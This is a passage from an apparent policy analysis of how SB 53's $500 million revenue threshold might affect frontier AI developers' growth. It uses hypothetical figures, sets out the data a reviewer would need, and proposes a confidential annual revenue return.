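At a 10% profit margin, the extra $40 million in revenue adds $4 million to the developer's profit, so crossing the limit pays in the first year if the new duties cost less than $4 million. Whether the limit discourages growth therefore depends on the cost of those duties, which nobody has measured.

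To find out whether the limit slowed this developer, a reviewer would need its monthly revenue for at least two years before and two years after it crossed the limit, the forecasts it made before crossing, and its added compliance costs. Monthly figures would help show whether growth had slowed or the company had only moved contracts into January.

The reviewer would also need to compare the developer with similar companies. Suppose the developer's growth fell from 30% a year to 8% as it approached the limit, while growth at similar software companies that train no frontier models fell from 28% to 11%. The developer slowed by 22 percentage points and the others by 17, so the general slowdown doesn't explain the remaining 5 points, or about $24 million in revenue.

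The limit might account for that $24 million, but so could a disappointing model or the loss of one large customer. The limit would be a much more likely explanation if the developer's internal plans showed that it turned down sales to stay below $500 million, and if its growth recovered after it crossed the limit.

Studying only developers that grew past SB 53's revenue limit, to $520 million for example, would miss those the limit held back. The greatest harm would be to a company that stayed at $480 million because of the limit. The state may never notice such a company, since SB 53 doesn't require developers below the limit to report their revenue. A confidential one-page annual return from every frontier developer, listing its revenue, AI spending and compliance costs, would fill most of this gap at very little expense.
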